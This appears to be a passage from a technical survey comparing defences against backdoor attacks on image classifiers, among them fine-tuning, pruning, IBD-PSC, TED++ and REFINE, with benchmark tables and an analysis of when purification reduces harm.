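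Yu, Fang and colleagues first trained 864 backdoored and 160 clean models to choose DFBScanner's statistics and thresholds. The most accurate version of DFBScanner has separate settings for each combination of dataset and architecture. An auditor who receives an unfamiliar kind of model would have to train a similar collection of models first.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

An owner who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by continuing to train the model on clean images. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* that this works less well when the attacker poisoned a smaller share of the training images. When at least 10% were poisoned with BadNets, Blended or SSBA triggers, retraining only the last layer cut the attack success rate (ASR) below 5%. When 1% were poisoned with BadNets triggers, fine-tuning the whole network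 still left an ASR of 99.8% and lowered clean accuracy (CA) from 94.5% to 92.1%.

At high poisoning rates, the network represents triggered images as a separate cluster, so a new last layer can break their link with the target label. At low rates, triggered images mix with clean images of the target class, so Min and colleagues replaced the last layer's weights with random ones, froze that layer and retrained everything before it. Across eight tests at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the average ASR was 74.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.1% after this version. The Label Consistent attack at 1% poisoning still had an ASR of 65.0%.

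Pruning removes neurons instead of retraining them. Fine-Pruning removes those that respond least to clean images, since they may serve only the trigger. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances. Guan and colleagues compared both with their own repair method, using BackdoorBench's default settings for the older defences. They also included DBD, which controls training from the start. The table gives averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on Tiny ImageNet:

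| Defence | CIFAR-10: CA | CIFAR-10: ASR | Tiny ImageNet: CA | Tiny ImageNet: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.31% | 88.18% | 54.31% | 99.01% |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.51% | 66.09% | 50.90% | 87.04% |
| ANP | 87.82% | 12.65% | 50.33% | 46.11% |
| DBD | 75.93% | 15.49% | 44.38% | 99.18% |
| Guan and colleagues' repair | 89.67% | 2.32% | 50.12% | 2.11% |

Fine-Pruning and ANP had 5% of the clean training images. DBD had the whole training set, including the poisoned images, but did nothing to stop the attacks on Tiny ImageNet. ANP's average there obscures a large difference between attacks, with an ASR of 0.07% for BadNets and 96.02% for Blended. ANP also can't run on the VGG19 network in these tests because it needs batch normalisation layers, which rescale the features between other layers.

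### Repairing a model from 100 suspect images

The repair method of Guan and colleagues needs no images known to be clean. It starts from 100 unlabelled images received while the model is in use, about ten of which carry a trigger. Its detector takes each image in turn, switches off neurons that respond strongly to it, and counts how many predictions in the batch change. If the image carries a trigger, switching off these neurons tends to disable the backdoor and change the predictions for the other triggered images too. The method treats the six images with the highest counts as triggered.

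It then estimates what each neuron contributes, using the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit from game theory:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\right].$$

The method removes neurons in a random order $\pi$. $S_\pi^i$ is the set of neurons left after neuron $i$ is removed, and $V$ measures how well the network performs. One version of $V$ counts how many of the six suspected images keep the label the original model gave them, and the other does the same for the whole batch. Averaging the changes in $V$ over 40 random orders gives a usable estimate of each neuron's effect. For the whole-batch version, the method averages absolute changes so that large positive and negative effects don't cancel out. It prunes neurons that matter a great deal to the suspected images and little to the rest.

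This approach works only after an attack has begun, and it works best when many incoming images carry a trigger. When only 1% did, Guan and colleagues pooled 20 batches and combined two detectors. The average attack success rate was then 5.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 84.5%.

The detector always selects the same number of suspect inputs, so a batch with no triggers would still lead to pruning. Guan and colleagues did not report that case, but when they chose the suspect inputs at random, the repaired models lost 8.6 points of clean accuracy and kept an attack success rate of 65.2%. An owner should therefore have good evidence of an attack before using this method.

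### Detectors that scale weights or follow activations

IBD-PSC applies SCALE-UP's idea to the weights of the model, which have no upper limit as pixel values do. It makes five copies of the model and multiplies the parameters of the last few batch normalisation layers by 1.5, scaling one more layer in each copy. Its score is the average confidence that the copies give to the original label $y'$:

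$$\mathrm{PSC}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\hat f_i(x)_{y'} .$$

The defence flags an image if its score exceeds 0.9. It chooses how many layers to scale by scaling one more at a time until the altered model mislabels more than 60% of a set of 100 clean images.

Under the assumptions of the theorem behind the method, enough scaling pushes any image into the target class. If the target were "horse", a clean photograph of a horse would therefore keep its label and look suspicious. This rarely happened in the tests with BadNets, but *IBD-PSC* reports that under WaNet the detector flagged 69.2% of clean images from the target class, compared with 8.2% from other classes.

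TED++ follows the image through the network. At each layer, it compares the image's activations with those of a few labelled clean images and records how far down the list of nearest neighbours the predicted class first appears:

$$R_\ell(x) = \min\{k : y(v_{(k)}) = f(x)\},$$

where $v_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest clean image at layer $\ell$ and $y$ gives its true class. Suppose a trigger makes the model label a ship "horse". In the middle layers, its nearest neighbours may still be ships, so "horse" appears late in the list. If the image lies unusually far from every clean horse, TED++ gives it the worst possible rank. It then flags images whose sequence of ranks differs from the patterns found in clean images.

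*TED++* compares both detectors with STRIP and SCALE-UP. These are AUROC values, with five clean images per class for TED++:

| Dataset | Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 0.641 | 0.964 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 0.739 | 0.688 | 0.995 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.974 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 0.460 | 0.600 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
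| CIFAR-10 | SSDT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.485 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | average of nine | 0.691 | 0.768 | 0.888 | 0.967 |
| German traffic signs | average of nine | 0.771 | 0.604 | 0.837 | 0.958 |

The attacks were strong. Before any detection, the backdoored CIFAR-10 models had a CA of 92.5% to 94.2% and an ASR of 87% to 100%. The traffic-sign models had a CA of 96.0% to 97.4% and an ASR of 91% to 100%.

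White-box detectors have a clear advantage on average, but not against every attack. TaCT's trigger works only on images from certain classes, and SSDT combines this restriction with triggers that vary between images. IBD-PSC did no better than guessing against SSDT on CIFAR-10, or against either TaCT or SSDT on traffic signs. STRIP also beat IBD-PSC on four of the nine traffic-sign attacks. Against Ada-Blend, an overlay attack designed to make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network, STRIP scored 0.939 and IBD-PSC 0.864. On Tiny ImageNet, TED++ scored 0.792 against SSDT and did worse than IBD-PSC on the other three attacks tested.

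The IBD-PSC paper also compares its method with TeCo. On CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC scored at least 0.972 on each of the seven attacks in the main comparison, while TeCo ranged from 0.675 on Blended to 0.998 on BadNets. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, TeCo scored 0.978 on BadNets, compared with 1.000 for IBD-PSC, but 0.690 on BATT, which uses a rotation of the image as its trigger. In both papers, the designers of the winning detector ran the comparison. The two papers report different results for the older methods, and reruns of the purifiers vary in the same way.

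### REFINE: changing the image and the meaning of the answer

*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adds a network that redraws each image before it reaches the model, and a fixed random mapping that translates each label the model outputs into a different one.

If the mapping turns "truck" into "ship", the redrawing network learns to alter a clean image of a ship so that the model classifies it as a truck, and the mapping then returns "ship". The model no longer has to classify the redrawn image as a ship, so the network can change the image much more than an ordinary purifier can.

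Chen and colleagues train the network on unlabelled clean images, using the labels that the original model gives them. The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{group}} .$$

The first part of REFINE's loss rewards the right label after translation. The second makes redrawn images of the same class resemble each other and differ from those of other classes. Minimising this loss requires gradients that pass through the model, so the main version of REFINE is a white-box defence, even though it never changes the model's weights. Wang and colleagues also class REFINE among the methods that depend on a model's internals.

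The motivation is a theorem that the average change in the model's predictions is at most a constant times the distance between the distributions of features before and after cleaning. Chen and colleagues conclude that cleaners which preserve the features cannot change the predictions enough to defeat a backdoor. But the theorem doesn't rule out a cleaner that makes large changes to triggered images and small ones to clean images, as TRIM and BDMAE are designed to do.

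### Image cleaners against white-box removal

REFINE's paper gives the most direct comparison between the two kinds of removal. Chen and colleagues tested three black-box cleaners and three methods that reconstruct the trigger and then train a cleaner to remove it. One of these uses the trigger found by Neural Cleanse, so its results don't measure Neural Cleanse's own repair. The cells give CA and then ASR, in per cent, for a residual network on CIFAR-10:

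| Defence | Type | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Label Consistent | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 91.2 / 100 | 91.0 / 100 | 91.2 / 100 | 92.1 / 96.0 | 91.9 / 99.0 |
| ShrinkPad | black-box | 84.5 / 13.4 | 84.0 / 5.9 | 84.5 / 34.8 | 85.9 / 9.6 | 85.6 / 26.7 |
| BDMAE | black-box | 89.5 / 3.2 | 89.1 / 84.8 | 87.5 / 99.9 | 90.2 / 4.6 | 90.0 / 43.8 |
| ZIP | black-box | 82.0 / 19.1 | 81.5 / 3.7 | 81.8 / 7.6 | 81.9 / 90.1 | 81.4 / 46.2 |
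| Neural Cleanse with a cleaner | white-box | 76.4 / 37.4 | 87.3 / 89.5 | 83.8 / 6.2 | 83.6 / 38.7 | 82.6 / 37.4 |
| UNICORN | white-box | 86.1 / 23.0 | 84.1 / 53.5 | 85.6 / 6.7 | 75.1 / 1.9 | 80.7 / 19.5 |
| BTI-DBF | white-box | 89.1 / 5.6 | 87.4 / 61.5 | 88.6 / 4.4 | 89.5 / 88.9 | 89.3 / 31.5 |
| REFINE | white-box | 90.4 / 0.8 | 89.9 / 1.7 | 90.3 / 1.0 | 91.0 / 0.8 | 90.5 / 1.1 |

All three trigger reconstructors left the Blended attack with an ASR above 50%, while ShrinkPad left it with 5.9%. Chen and colleagues show that BTI-DBF failed because the overlay it reconstructed looked very different from the real one, so the cleaner learned to remove the wrong pattern.

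Access to the model helped more against BATT. ShrinkPad, BDMAE and ZIP all left an ASR of about 99% or 100%, because none of them reverses BATT's rotation of the image. The three trigger reconstructors, which need access to the model, all cut the ASR below 6%. But on a 50-class subset of ImageNet, UNICORN left an ASR of 41.9% against BATT, and all three reconstructors left more than 95% against Blended.

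REFINE had the lowest ASR in nearly every test on both datasets, but the translation makes this figure hard to interpret. If a trigger on a ship image survives the redrawing and the model still outputs "horse", the mapping turns this into "frog". The attack then counts as a failure, even though the ship still has the wrong label. If every trigger still worked perfectly, translation alone would reduce ASR to zero.

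Removing the translation while keeping the rest of REFINE raised the ASR from 0.7% to 70.8% for BadNets and from 0.9% to 99.5% for WaNet. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the translation giving the redrawing network more freedom to destroy triggers. They may be right, but the same results could arise if many triggers still worked and the translation merely gave their target a different label. Poisoned accuracy (PA) would distinguish between these explanations, but Chen and colleagues report only CA and ASR.

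REFINE also needs a lot of clean data. With all of the available CIFAR-10 images, CA was 91.2% under BadNets, compared with 92.3% without a defence. With a fifth of those images, CA fell to 83.9%. Images from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same classes but a different mix of pictures, worked better than the small CIFAR-10 sample, giving a CA of 88.4% and an ASR of 1.4%.

### REFINE without access to the weights

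Chen and colleagues also tested a black-box version of REFINE. They sent unlabelled images to the protected model, collected its full class probabilities and trained a surrogate model to imitate them. They then trained REFINE's redrawing network on the surrogate and used the network with the original model. CA fell by an average of 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, and ASR stayed below 4% for all seven attacks.

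A customer could do this with a service that returns probabilities, but might not need REFINE afterwards. Even without a defence, the surrogate had an average CA of 91.4%, compared with 88.4% for the original model with REFINE. Its ASR was below 5% for six of the seven attacks, because it was trained on clean images and learned the task but not the trigger. The exception was WaNet, whose backdoor transferred to the surrogate with an ASR of 99.8%. The customer would therefore have to check the surrogate, but they would own its weights and could use any white-box method on it.

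### Why the staged cleaners have no clear place in this ranking

Chen and colleagues compare REFINE with ShrinkPad, BDMAE and ZIP, but not with SampDetox, BDFirewall or Lite-BD, the staged designs that came later or aimed at more kinds of trigger. Researchers compared those three mainly with other black-box methods.

Comparing figures across papers would be misleading. BDFirewall left an average ASR of 2.5% on CIFAR-10, and Guan and colleagues' repair left 2.3%. Both groups used the same type of residual network and took their attacks from BackdoorBench, but the sets of attacks differed. Li and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the training images for most attacks on BDFirewall, while Guan and colleagues poisoned 1% in most of their CIFAR-10 tests. The fine-tuning results show that the poisoning rate alone can determine whether a defence works.

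The practical requirements are easier to compare:

| Defence | Access to the model | Images needed beforehand | Work for each later image | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or pruning | weights | clean images, often 5% of the training set | none | a label from the repaired model |
| Guan and colleagues' repair | weights | about 100, some with triggers | none | a label from the repaired model |
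| IBD-PSC | weights | 100 clean | six predictions | a flag |
| TED++ | activations | at least two clean images per class | one prediction and comparisons at each layer | a flag |
| REFINE | gradients | thousands of clean images, unlabelled | one pass through the redrawing network | a translated label |
| SampDetox | none | enough to train or adapt a diffusion model | up to 140 denoising steps | a label for the cleaned image |
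| BDFirewall | none | clean proxy data and a diffusion model | three stages | a label for the cleaned image |
| Lite-BD | returned labels | none from the task | 2 to 13 predictions | a label for the cleaned or original image |

Repairing a model takes computation only once, but any loss of accuracy affects every later image. REFINE requires both initial training and processing for each image. It took about 37 minutes to train on one graphics card and then processed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 6.3 seconds.

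IBD-PSC and TED++ only flag images. A repaired model might recover the true label, but Min et al., Guan et al. and Chen et al. all judge success by CA and ASR. SampDetox, BDFirewall and Lite-BD also report PA, so there is better evidence of how often they recover the true label.

### When cleaning every image improves accuracy

A purifier that lowers CA is worth using only if it prevents enough harm from triggered images. BDFirewall's BadNets results on CIFAR-10 give an example. The defence lowered CA from 91.33% to 87.13% and raised PA from 4.66% to 84.73%. If a share $p$ of all incoming images carries the trigger, overall accuracy improves when

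$$(1-p)\,0.8713 + p\,0.8473 \;>\; (1-p)\,0.9133 + p\,0.0466 .$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{0.0420}{0.0420 + 0.8007} \approx 0.0498 .$$

About one image in 20 would have to carry a trigger for BDFirewall to correct as many mistakes as it causes. If only 10 in 10,000 did, it would correct about eight of them and cause about 420 extra mistakes on clean images.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm and a triggered image that receives the target label does $K$ units. About 95% of triggered images receive that label without a defence, and 2.38% do with BDFirewall. If one image in 1,000 carries a trigger, BDFirewall reduces total harm once $K$ exceeds about 45. The threshold rises to about 4,500 if one in 100,000 does.

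A face scanner on a secure door could easily justify such values, but the purifier would usually do more harm than good in a service that sorts holiday photographs.

The purifier isn't always the better choice when mistakes are serious. A car that misreads a clean stop sign because purification damaged the image may be in as much danger as one that misreads a triggered sign. Hundreds of extra mistakes on clean signs could then outweigh a few prevented attacks. The owner has to check which labels change and what each error leads to, because CA alone doesn't measure either.

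The share of triggered images is also under the attacker's control. An attacker may send none for months and then send 50 in an hour. With an ASR of 2.38% and independent results, the chance that at least one of 50 triggered images succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.0238)^{50} \approx 0.70 .$$

If one success is enough to open the door, a purifier with a low ASR still needs a limit on repeated attempts.
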